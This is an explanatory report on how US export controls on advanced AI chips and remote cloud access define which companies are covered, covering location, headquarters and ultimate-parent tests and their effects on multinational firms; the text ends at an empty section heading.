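# Which companies AI chip and cloud export rules cover, and how the definitions affect firms that span several countries

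## How compute export rules work, and why they must say who is covered

Export controls require sellers to get government permission before certain goods leave the country or change hands abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run advanced AI models, mainly to keep those chips from China. In November 2026 it extended them to part of the chip rental business. Such rules must define which hardware they control and which buyers and users they restrict. Defining the hardware is a matter of arithmetic, but defining the buyers is harder because a company can have its legal seat in one country and its owners and engineers in several others.

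### Licences, BIS and the EAR

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on commercial goods and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most exports need no permission. For the rest, the seller needs an export licence, which is BIS's permission to send particular items to a particular recipient for a stated use.

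BIS announces in advance whether it expects to approve or deny applications. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) set a presumption of denial for applications to send AI chips to China and a presumption of approval for those to most other destinations. A licence requirement with a presumption of denial comes close to a ban. The EAR also contain licence exceptions, which let a seller ship without applying for a licence if the transaction meets set conditions.

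The seller has to work out whether a sale needs a licence, starting with eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*. This official catalogue of controlled items gives each type of item a number and pairs it with a table of countries. For a shotgun with a barrel at least 24 inches long, for example, one column of countries applies whoever the buyer is, and another also applies if the gun is for sale to police. Whether a sale needs a licence therefore depends on the item, the destination and sometimes the customer. BIS built the chip rules in the same way.

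### How US rules reach sales between foreign countries

The EAR still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers shipments out of the country, and BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* covers shipments from one foreign country to another. The EAR also cover in-country transfers, in which an item's user or use changes within a single foreign country. A distributor in Malaysia that resells controlled American chips to a buyer in Vietnam therefore has to follow the EAR, even if neither party has an office in the United States.

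Many of the chips never enter the United States. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the AI chips that the American company Nvidia designs. Two provisions bring foreign-made goods under the EAR. The *de minimis* provision covers a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. The foreign direct product rules cover a foreign product if it comes from specified American technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment does. Almost every advanced chip plant uses American tools, so the direct product rules cover nearly all AI chips, wherever they are made.

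Under BIS's latest rule, the direct product rule for advanced computing still applies to destinations worldwide, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The law firm adds that a reseller who knows of a prohibited data-centre use cannot rely on the *de minimis* provision. Building a few American chips into a mostly foreign server does not free the server from the new control.

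### Country Group D:5, advanced computing items and TPP

The EAR sort countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, matters most for AI chips. It includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose, but Macau does not. When the first chip controls came out, BIS told exporters in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) that requirements specific to China did not apply to Macau, though they should watch for warning signs when shipping there. BIS has since added Macau by name, which is why the rules repeat the phrase "Country Group D:5 or Macau".

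"Advanced computing items" are the controlled hardware. The core entries on the Commerce Control List are 3A090, for chips, and 4A090, for computers containing them. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that the term also covers related products listed under other numbers when they contain such chips.

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP):

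TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

In *peak FLOPS*, the engineer Glenn Lockwood derives the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, from its hardware. The chip has 528 tensor cores, the units that do matrix arithmetic, and each performs 1,024 operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, for a total of 540,672 operations per cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, the chip performs about 989.4 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 989.4 by the numbers' bit length, 16, gives a TPP of about 15,831. The most tightly controlled class of chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips with high performance for their area, so the H100 is well above that threshold.

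Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, a designer can't change the score just by switching to shorter numbers. An H100 does roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and its TPP is the same for both. Nvidia also advertises double the speed for data in which half the values are zero, but Lockwood points out that the chip does no extra arithmetic in that case, and the TPP calculation doesn't count the doubling.

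The EAR, as reproduced on the trade website CustomsMobile, require licence applicants to add up the TPP of every chip in an item, so a server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 126,650. Adding TPP across chips also lets BIS set limits for whole data centres.

### Shipping a chip and renting time on one

A company can use an H100 without owning one by renting time on a chip in someone else's data centre, sending its data over the network and receiving the results. For most of the history of cloud computing, the EAR restricted the sale of the hardware but not its rental, because they apply when an item moves or changes hands, and a rented chip stays where it is.

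In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion, a written reply to a company that had asked how the rules applied to its business. BIS (2009) reasoned that a cloud provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the customer, so the service falls outside the EAR. If the provider also sends the customer controlled software or technical manuals, that part is an export. BIS also concluded that the provider was not the exporter of the customer's results, because the customer gets the main benefit of them, and that the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

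Under the opinion, Americans still needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, a definition that matters a great deal in the later chip rules. Some computers had been shipped under a licence exception that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them even remotely. BIS concluded that this restriction could not sensibly apply to a cloud service in which a job might run on any of many machines and nobody could tell which.

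BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that customers use on a remote server without downloading it. The company that made the 2009 request had described customers storing data or running predetermined programs. At that scale, the difference between selling and renting probably mattered little.

Remote access to chips mattered much more once China could not freely buy the best ones. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that US controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would have needed a licence. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported that Chinese technology companies had turned to data centres in Southeast Asia for the computing power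 to train new models.

BIS responded with the remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, which BIS (2026) presented as bringing controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipment. The rule attaches the restriction to the hardware rather than declaring that renting is exporting. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence to ship advanced computing items to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. A data centre that takes on such customers after the chips arrive also needs a licence.

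Wiley's lawyers think this materially narrows the 2009 position without overturning it. The state of the law before November is also disputed. Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely are "contestable".

### The rules step by step

- October 2022: BIS controls exports to China of advanced AI chips and computers containing them, and restricts supercomputer uses.
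- October 2023: BIS widens the list of destinations and adds companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever they operate, with effect from 17 November.
- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which would require licences for AI chips worldwide.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- September 2025: BIS issues the Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on listed parties to companies they own by 50 percent or more; it is under suspension until 10 January 2027.
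- May 2026: BIS confirms that the headquarters requirement of 2023 still applies.
- November 2026: BIS brings the remote access rule into force, adds licence requirements for five more countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

The May 2026 step cleared up confusion that BIS had created. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide requirement. When BIS then stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed too, and BIS said it had not.

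The November 2026 rule refers to "super intelligence (SI)" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence (AI)". President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes its purpose as replacing the older term. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the order makes "super intelligence" the government's preferred term in official documents. The November rule's "advanced SI items" still fall under entries 3A090 and 4A090, so the new term does not limit the rule to a more powerful kind of system.

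### Who is covered

No US chip rule defines an "AI company". Each specifies an item and a place or party, and some also specify a use or quantity. A supermarket chain and an AI laboratory, both headquartered in Shanghai, would each need a licence to order H100s for a subsidiary in Japan. A company's business matters only where BIS has written a use into the rule. The remote access rule does this by exempting "commercial recommender systems" from its data-centre licence requirement. These systems pick products or posts for users of online shops and social media.

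The tests that decide coverage are these:

- A location test covers shipments to a stated country, whoever receives them.
- The headquarters test covers a company if it, or the ultimate parent at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in a restricted country.
- The ownership test covers a company because restricted parties own a stated share of it.
- A named list, chiefly BIS's Entity List, covers foreign parties that BIS has singled out.
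- A use test covers a transaction because of what the recipient will do with the chips.
- A quantity test covers a customer only above a stated amount of computing power.

Individual people can trigger the rules as well, since releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export.

Any of these tests can be over-inclusive, catching companies that do not pose the risk behind the rule, or under-inclusive, missing companies that do. For example, over-inclusion was a problem in the October 2022 controls, which restricted supplies to certain chip factories in China, including some that belonged to foreign multinationals. BIS acknowledged issuing authorisations "in limited circumstance" so that companies could keep operating. Under-inclusion was a problem until the remote access rule, because the controls missed a Beijing company that trained its models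 on rented chips in Malaysia.

Rules that miss fewer risky companies tend to cover more harmless ones, and vice versa. The headquarters test that BIS added in 2023 covered foreign subsidiaries that could have bought chips for a Chinese parent's AI work, but also subsidiaries with no such plans. Complexity is a separate problem. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that companies without specialist knowledge would "over-comply" and refuse lawful trade. BIS published the objection and disputed it.

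The hardest cases are mixed-nationality firms, whose founders, owners, legal seat, management or engineers are spread over countries that the rules treat differently. One example would be a start-up with its legal seat in Singapore, two Chinese founders, mostly American investors, and engineers in Shenzhen and London. Chips for the Shenzhen office need a licence because of their destination. Singapore is among the five added countries, so chips for the office there have needed a licence since November 2026, unless the firm counts as headquartered in the United States. For the London office, the need for a licence depends on whether the firm's headquarters is in China, and a company whose founders run it from two or three cities may not have an obvious headquarters.

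## Coverage by location: where the chips or the factory are

The location test is the simplest because it depends only on where the goods are going. The buyer's nationality doesn't affect whether the seller has to apply for a licence, though BIS may consider it when deciding whether to grant one. The test is easy to apply, since a seller normally knows the delivery address. But an address is weak evidence of who controls a company, and goods can be moved elsewhere after delivery.

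How BIS treats a licence application depends on more than the destination. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review. The change covers Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips, if they meet conditions that include being on sale in the United States. An H200 bound for Shanghai still needs a licence, but the seller now has some chance of getting one.

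### China in the October 2022 rule

The October 2022 rule applied the location test to both chips and factories. Sellers needed a licence to send AI chips to China or to supply plants there that made advanced chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, also described the rule in terms of location in *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023), which refers to limits on development and production "in China".

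A German carmaker's research lab in Shanghai therefore needed a licence for Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the time. A Chinese internet company could order the same chips for its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, unless it was on a list of named companies. BIS said the controls were meant to keep China from modernising its military with critical technologies. By that standard, the Chinese company should have needed the licence, not the German lab. BIS closed the gap for Chinese companies abroad a year later by adding the headquarters test.

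For factories, the rule set technical thresholds. It covered a plant in China that made any of the following:

- logic chips (processors) of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer
- NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and servers, with 128 or more layers
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with features of 18 nanometres or less

The plant's ownership did not affect whether a supplier needed a licence. There is a reasonable case for ignoring ownership, since the Chinese authorities can reach machines inside a Korean-owned plant in China, and engineers who learn to run them can take jobs with Chinese competitors. But BIS did consider ownership when deciding whether to grant a licence. It announced a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned plants and case-by-case review for plants whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or an allied country.

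### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China

Three foreign companies had plants above the thresholds. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an. SK Hynix, the other big South Korean memory maker, makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, at a plant it bought from Intel. TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. Industry estimates vary but put Xi'an at roughly 40 percent of Samsung's NAND output and Wuxi at around 40 percent of SK Hynix's DRAM. Taiwan's economy ministry put Nanjing at only about 3 percent of TSMC's capacity in 2025.

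Plants like these need a steady supply of American machines, spare parts and service visits. Memory makers also re-equip their lines every few years, because each new generation of chips stores more data for the same money, and a plant that can't upgrade eventually isn't worth running. Even if BIS was sure to grant every licence, waiting for one before each shipment would have been a problem.

Within days of the rule, BIS gave the companies one-year authorisations that let their suppliers carry on. In October 2023 it moved the two Korean companies to a standing permission called validated end-user status. Under this status, BIS approves a named plant once, and suppliers can then ship agreed items to it without further licences. TSMC's Nanjing plant got the same status in 2024.

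In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the standing permission from the Korean companies' plants at the end of the year, and TSMC soon learned that its Nanjing plant would lose it too. BIS called the arrangement a loophole and argued that it favoured foreign companies over American ones, since no American-owned chip plant in China had it. BIS expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications a year. It intended to approve what the existing plants needed to keep running, but not supplies for expanding them or upgrading their technology.

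BIS settled on annual licences. Samsung and SK Hynix received approval for 2026 in late December 2025, and TSMC confirmed on 1 January 2026 that its Nanjing factory had a licence covering its suppliers as a group. The companies do not have to apply for each shipment, but an annual licence expires at the end of the year unless BIS renews it.

The three companies went from yearly permission to standing permission and back, although the location and ownership of their plants did not change. The location test covered them by accident, and they have since relied on BIS's discretion for protection. That worked reasonably well for three of the world's largest chip makers, two of which had the South Korean government lobbying for them. A small foreign-owned firm in China with the same problem would have had much less bargaining power.

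### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It extended the location test from a list of risky countries to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan | Few limits for companies also headquartered in this tier |
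| Middle | Most of the world, including Singapore, Brazil, India, Poland and Switzerland | Licences, with a cap for each country |
| Restricted | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial |

The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP (total processing performance) up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, about 1,700 H100s and more than most universities would want, needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

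The licence exception for allies applied only if a company was located in an allied country and either it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in one, according to the legal summary *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*. A Japanese company's data centre in Berlin qualified. Poland did not count as an allied country under the exception, so neither a Polish company's data centre in Berlin nor a German company's data centre in Warsaw qualified.

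Where a large cloud company was headquartered also determined whether it could get a general approval to build in middle-tier countries. A company headquartered in a top-tier country could get one, but it had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company headquartered in a middle-tier country could get only a narrower approval for each country, with a fixed limit on its computing power there.

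Nvidia and Oracle immediately objected that the rule would shrink the market for American technology and send customers to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft accepted the security conditions but wanted the caps removed, arguing that countries unsure of their future supply would look for other suppliers. The European Commission complained that the rule split the European Union, a single market in which goods are supposed to move freely. Only ten of the 27 member states were in the top tier. Poland and Switzerland also protested.

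The rule's defenders replied that the caps were generous compared with what most countries were buying and that the small-order exemption covered ordinary users. They also argued that a worldwide rule was harder to evade than a list of suspect countries, since a smuggler can move to a country that isn't on the list. The AI company Anthropic supported the rule but wanted a lower limit for the small-order exemption, because smugglers could split a large purchase into many small ones.

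Much of this dispute depends on whether Chinese suppliers could have filled the gap. In the short run they probably could not. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for use in China. Microsoft's point about the longer run is harder to dismiss, because countries plan data centres years ahead. The complaint about the EU is valid regardless of what Chinese suppliers can make.

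BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. Morrison Foerster says that industry and US partners and allies had protested against it. The announcement also caused the confusion over the headquarters requirement that *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) recounts. The Trump administration said, among other objections, that the rule insulted dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-class status.

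### The five-country licence of November 2026

Eighteen months later, the same administration issued a rule that singled out five friendly countries. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced computing items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Singaporean distributor needs a licence to sell a server to a buyer in Singapore. The rule also restores older licence requirements for country groups D:1 and D:4, which included much of Central Asia and the Middle East when BIS first applied chip controls to them in 2023.

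BIS justifies the rule by the risk of diversion, in which someone buys chips legally and then passes them to a party who could not have got a licence. It calls this risk in the five countries "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and "unacceptable" a few pages later. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for either description.

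One public case helps to explain why Singapore and Indonesia are on the list, but not why Brazil is. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries. Indonesian officials raided its subsidiary there and found unused server racks with the chips missing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and is cooperating with US inspectors.

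BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

No licence is needed to send the chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the exports must be reported. Stan describes the exempt companies as filing monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster place the duty on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. On the law firm's reading, when an American data-centre operator buys chips from a supplier, the supplier files the reports, and the operator reports only if it moves the chips itself.

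The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower standing in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may put companies involved in evasion on the Entity List. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

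### Who bears the burden

The table applies the five-country requirement to some hypothetical buyers of H100s, none of them with any tie to China.

| Buyer's headquarters | Where the chips go | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Data centre in Johor, Malaysia | No, with reporting |
| Malaysia | Data centre in Johor | Yes |
| France | Data centre in Johor | Yes |
| Singapore (a university) | Campus in Singapore | Yes |
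| Singapore, with a US ultimate parent | Office in Singapore | No, with reporting |
| Brazil | Data centre in São Paulo | Yes |
| Brazil | Data centre in Santiago, Chile | No |

A university research cluster of 64 H100s has a TPP of about 1 million, one-twelfth of the level at which the separate data-centre licence applies to computing power for Chinese companies. BIS's outline of the five-country requirement has no such minimum. It also has no counterpart to the 1,700-chip allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, so on paper the university is worse off than it would have been under that rule, which the administration scrapped for being too harsh. The supplier applies for the licence, but the university has to document what the chips are for. US regulations give the agencies up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and this period can be paused while they wait for answers.

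The bigger harm to the Brazilian cloud firm may be to its competitive position. An American rival in São Paulo can have the same servers running while the Brazilian firm's supplier is still waiting for a licence. That gives customers who need computing power quickly a reason to rent from the American company, and lenders a reason to charge the Brazilian firm more. The Brazilian firm could avoid the licence by building in Chile, but that wouldn't help customers who need their data to stay in Brazil.

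The rules also affect companies that design chips, because plants such as TSMC's must presume that any advanced logic chip they make is a controlled AI chip unless the designer or the packaging company can show otherwise. Under the earlier version of this presumption, one way to rebut it was for an approved packaging company to attest that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut it for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. A Singaporean start-up designing a camera processor could therefore find it harder to get its product made, even though it does not design chips for AI training.

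The obvious reason for the American exclusion is that US prosecutors can reach a company headquartered in the United States more easily than one in Jakarta. But headquarters location is a rough proxy for diversion risk, since the rule exempts even a careless American operator while requiring a careful French one to get a licence. A reseller that used to route chips through Malaysia can also try a neighbouring country that BIS hasn't listed. BIS can add countries to close such routes, but only after it has spotted them.

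### Reactions in the five countries

Singapore's government avoided confrontation. According to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), two ministries said that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to get round other countries' laws. They were also talking to the US authorities about "trusted access" for Singapore companies, which suggests that they hope for something closer to the American exclusion. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would look more closely at data centres, Ang reports. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about the likely effects.

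Malaysia has the most at stake. It has drawn nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centres and cloud computing brought in RM123.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone. Investors and lenders have begun to reassess the risks, particularly for projects that depend on Chinese customers.

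Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators on 18 November to comply. His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). He was still asking the United States how the licensing would work and what it meant for data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

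By 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's tone had sharpened. He accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). That amounts to rejecting the five-country licence, which exempts American firms. Johari meanwhile told parliament that Malaysia lacked proper records of who was buying the chips and had asked Washington for the importers' names, The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports. BIS is threatening to penalise countries that tolerate evasion, but Malaysia does not know which companies on its soil have the chips. On 6 December Anwar called the matter "quite worrying" but under control for now, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

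The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that BIS never explains why Brazil is on the list, and suggests that the most likely reason is a data centre being built at the port of Pecém for TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance. If that is right, the location test covers sales that the headquarters test could not. Chips sold to ByteDance itself already needed a licence anywhere in the world, but chips sold to a Brazilian company that runs a data centre for ByteDance did not. Closing that gap by location means that every other Brazilian buyer now needs a licence too.

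## Coverage by headquarters and ultimate parent company

Under the headquarters test, whether a seller needs a licence depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not where the chips are delivered. A seller needs a licence to supply AI chips to ByteDance in Norway, because ByteDance has its headquarters in China, but doesn't need one to supply a Norwegian firm there. This makes the test much more selective than a country-wide licence requirement. But sellers have to work out where each customer has its headquarters and which company is its ultimate parent, and BIS has given them very little help with either.

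### The wording of 2023

The EAR section *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that the chips are for a company that has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or for one whose "ultimate parent company" does. BIS brought this test into force on 17 November 2023. The section gives one example, a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider located elsewhere. Because the EAR defines "knowledge" broadly, a seller can't simply ignore signs that a customer has a Chinese parent.

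BIS (2025) says it widened its controls in 2023 partly in response to public reports that Chinese companies were circumventing them by buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. When it asked for comments on the new test, it said the goal was to limit access to advanced computing by companies from the restricted countries. That goes further than keeping chips out of China, since a company can remotely use chips in Madrid from an office in Shenzhen.

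The test also covers foreign-made chips. The advanced computing foreign direct product rule applied to a list of destinations, but *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* notes that it became global for products going to companies that meet the test.

The headquarters test applies to shipments to every country except the United States. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) confirms that "worldwide" controls do not apply to shipments into the United States, because those are not exports. The test would therefore stop a Chinese company from buying H100s for a data centre in Madrid, but not for one in Virginia.

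BIS did not originally apply a presumption of denial to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. It added one in April 2024, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*, a law firm's summary, but kept case-by-case review for everything except the most powerful data-centre chips. For some less sensitive products, a seller could also use a licence exception by notifying BIS and waiting up to 25 days for an answer. The Madrid office therefore had a reasonable chance of getting a high-end graphics card, but very little chance of getting an H100.

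### What counts as a headquarters

In the 2023 rule, BIS asked the public how to define companies headquartered in a restricted country, and whether exporters could get the information needed to identify them. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) replied that BIS could use a simple, objective fact, such as the place of incorporation, or weigh several connections between a company and a country, which the association called a "nexus" test. The association wanted BIS to use the place of incorporation.

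A test based only on where the parent company is incorporated would have been easy to apply, but it would have defeated the rule's purpose. Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology groups, both have parent companies incorporated in the Cayman Islands, which are not in Country Group D:5. A nexus test would cover both, since their managers work in China. But two sellers could apply that test to the same customer and reach opposite conclusions, and the more cautious seller would lose the sale.

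Lenovo, the computer maker, has headquarters in both Beijing and Morrisville, North Carolina. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024) reports Lenovo's objection that the headquarters test is hard to apply to dual-headquartered companies, which it called increasingly common. Lenovo wanted BIS to exempt companies if nobody in a restricted country directs their day-to-day operations, even if their ultimate parent is there. This would help a European firm that a Chinese group has bought but does not manage. But the exemption would offer little security, because the group could start directing the firm after the chips arrived.

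Sellers also wanted to know how much checking was enough. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked whether each customer had to certify its headquarters, whether a seller could rely on the customer's website, and how often it had to check again, since a headquarters can move without notice. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) points out that detailed ownership information on private companies is generally not public. The council, which represents American companies doing business with China, asked BIS for a regularly updated list of companies that meet the test.

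BIS's December 2023 FAQs used both "headquartered" and "ultimate parent" without defining either. Akin found no guidance on their meaning in the April 2024 corrections. BIS's May 2026 guidance didn't define the terms, and its June addition to that guidance dealt only with which products were covered. In November 2026, BIS based the remote access rule on the same wording.

### One ultimate parent or several

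The term "ultimate parent company" is hard to apply even when everyone agrees where each company has its headquarters. The law firm Baker McKenzie recalls that the 2023 requirement immediately raised the question of whether a company could have more than one ultimate parent.

Suppose a Chinese retailer and a Dutch logistics group each own half of a data-centre company in Valencia, and the Dutch group has the casting vote. If a company can have only one ultimate parent, the obvious choice is the owner with control:

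```
Valencia Cloud (headquarters: Spain)
 |
 |-- 50% + casting vote: Rotterdam Logistics (Netherlands)  <- ULTIMATE PARENT
 |
 |-- 50%: Singapore holding company
           |
           |-- 100%: Hangzhou Retail (China)

Headquarters test: no licence needed
```

If every company at the top of an ownership chain counts, the same shareholdings give the opposite result:

```
Valencia Cloud (headquarters: Spain)
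 |
 |-- 50% + casting vote: Rotterdam Logistics (Netherlands)  <- ULTIMATE PARENT
 |
 |-- 50%: Singapore holding company
           |
           |-- 100%: Hangzhou Retail (China)                <- ULTIMATE PARENT

Headquarters test: licence needed
```

Without the casting vote, the single-parent reading leaves the parent undetermined. The several-parents reading sets no minimum share, so if 50 percent makes Hangzhou Retail a parent, 30 percent might too. The US-China Business Council worried that the test could cover companies with minority Chinese ownership. BIS put no ownership figure in the test itself, though elsewhere in the same section it denied the presumption of approval to any company in an allied country if an entity headquartered in China owns a majority of it.

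Baker McKenzie thinks the May 2026 guidance arguably prolongs the debate, because it refers at one point to entities that have "ultimate parent companies", in the plural. This is weak evidence that one entity can have several ultimate parents, since the plural would also fit a group of entities with one parent each. The regulation uses the singular, which slightly favours the single-parent reading. But a seller who relies on that reading and is wrong will have exported illegally, so many sellers will probably treat Valencia Cloud as Chinese.

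### The enforcement gap of 2025 to 2026

For about a year, it was unclear whether BIS was still enforcing the headquarters test for the most powerful chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had merged that part of the test into its worldwide licence requirement, in a different section of the EAR. The headquarters requirement for the weaker class of controlled chips stayed in its original section.

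BIS announced in a May 2025 press release that it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, and promised a regulation to rescind the rule formally and a replacement later. Exporters asked, with good reason, whether the headquarters requirement had survived. Read literally, the announcement had the absurd result that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a licence for the weaker chips but perhaps not for the strongest.

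On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement announcement was a "rule" and so could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected the decision to have little practical effect, since the office cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

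On 29 May, an anonymous memo headed "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). It alleged that the administration had in effect left Chinese companies free to obtain the most advanced AI chips. BIS published its guidance on Sunday, 31 May. It reasoned that the headquarters requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so it still applied even though BIS had decided not to enforce that rule's new requirements.

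Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the administration's own policy had opened a loophole and whether companies had used it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tech Times. BIS's formal position is that it had enforced the requirement continuously since November 2023. Lawyers who spoke to Liu also saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls.

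BIS has the better legal argument. The worldwide licence requirement was still in the EAR, so selling the strongest chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary without a licence remained illegal. But the provision covered every destination, with no separate test for Chinese-headquartered companies, and BIS had announced in a press release that it would not enforce it. An honest compliance officer could easily have concluded that no licence was needed, and a less honest one could have used the same reasoning as an excuse.

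It is unknown how many chips Chinese companies bought in this way. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) repeats a South China Morning Post estimate that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, but that estimate comes from a single unnamed source and is weak evidence. If it is right, the number was at least as large as the 200,000 AI chips that BIS's head had given as the upper limit for Huawei's production in 2025. Tom's Hardware also suggests that the purchases could explain a 366 percent jump in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, but the country's data-centre boom would have pushed shipments up anyway. The period lasted just over a year, from May 2025 to the end of May 2026, rather than the 18 months that Tech Times gives.

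The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres continue to use, store, service or dispose of the chips they already had, provided that they otherwise complied with the EAR. Without this relief, an operator might have had to switch off its servers, because General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars companies from dealing in items that they know someone has exported illegally. BIS didn't define "bona fide operators", and Baker McKenzie thinks the term could cover several kinds of business. A Malaysian landlord that hosts a Chinese customer's servers presumably qualifies. It is less clear whether the Chinese customer's own subsidiary does, although the test was meant to stop that company.

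The relief lasts only "until further notice" and doesn't cover new purchases. Baker McKenzie advises operators to recheck their obligations whenever they take on clients or add capacity. The relief also doesn't protect the companies that sold the chips. The guidance only refers them to BIS's voluntary self-disclosure procedure, through which companies report their own violations.

### Chip designers and foreign foundries

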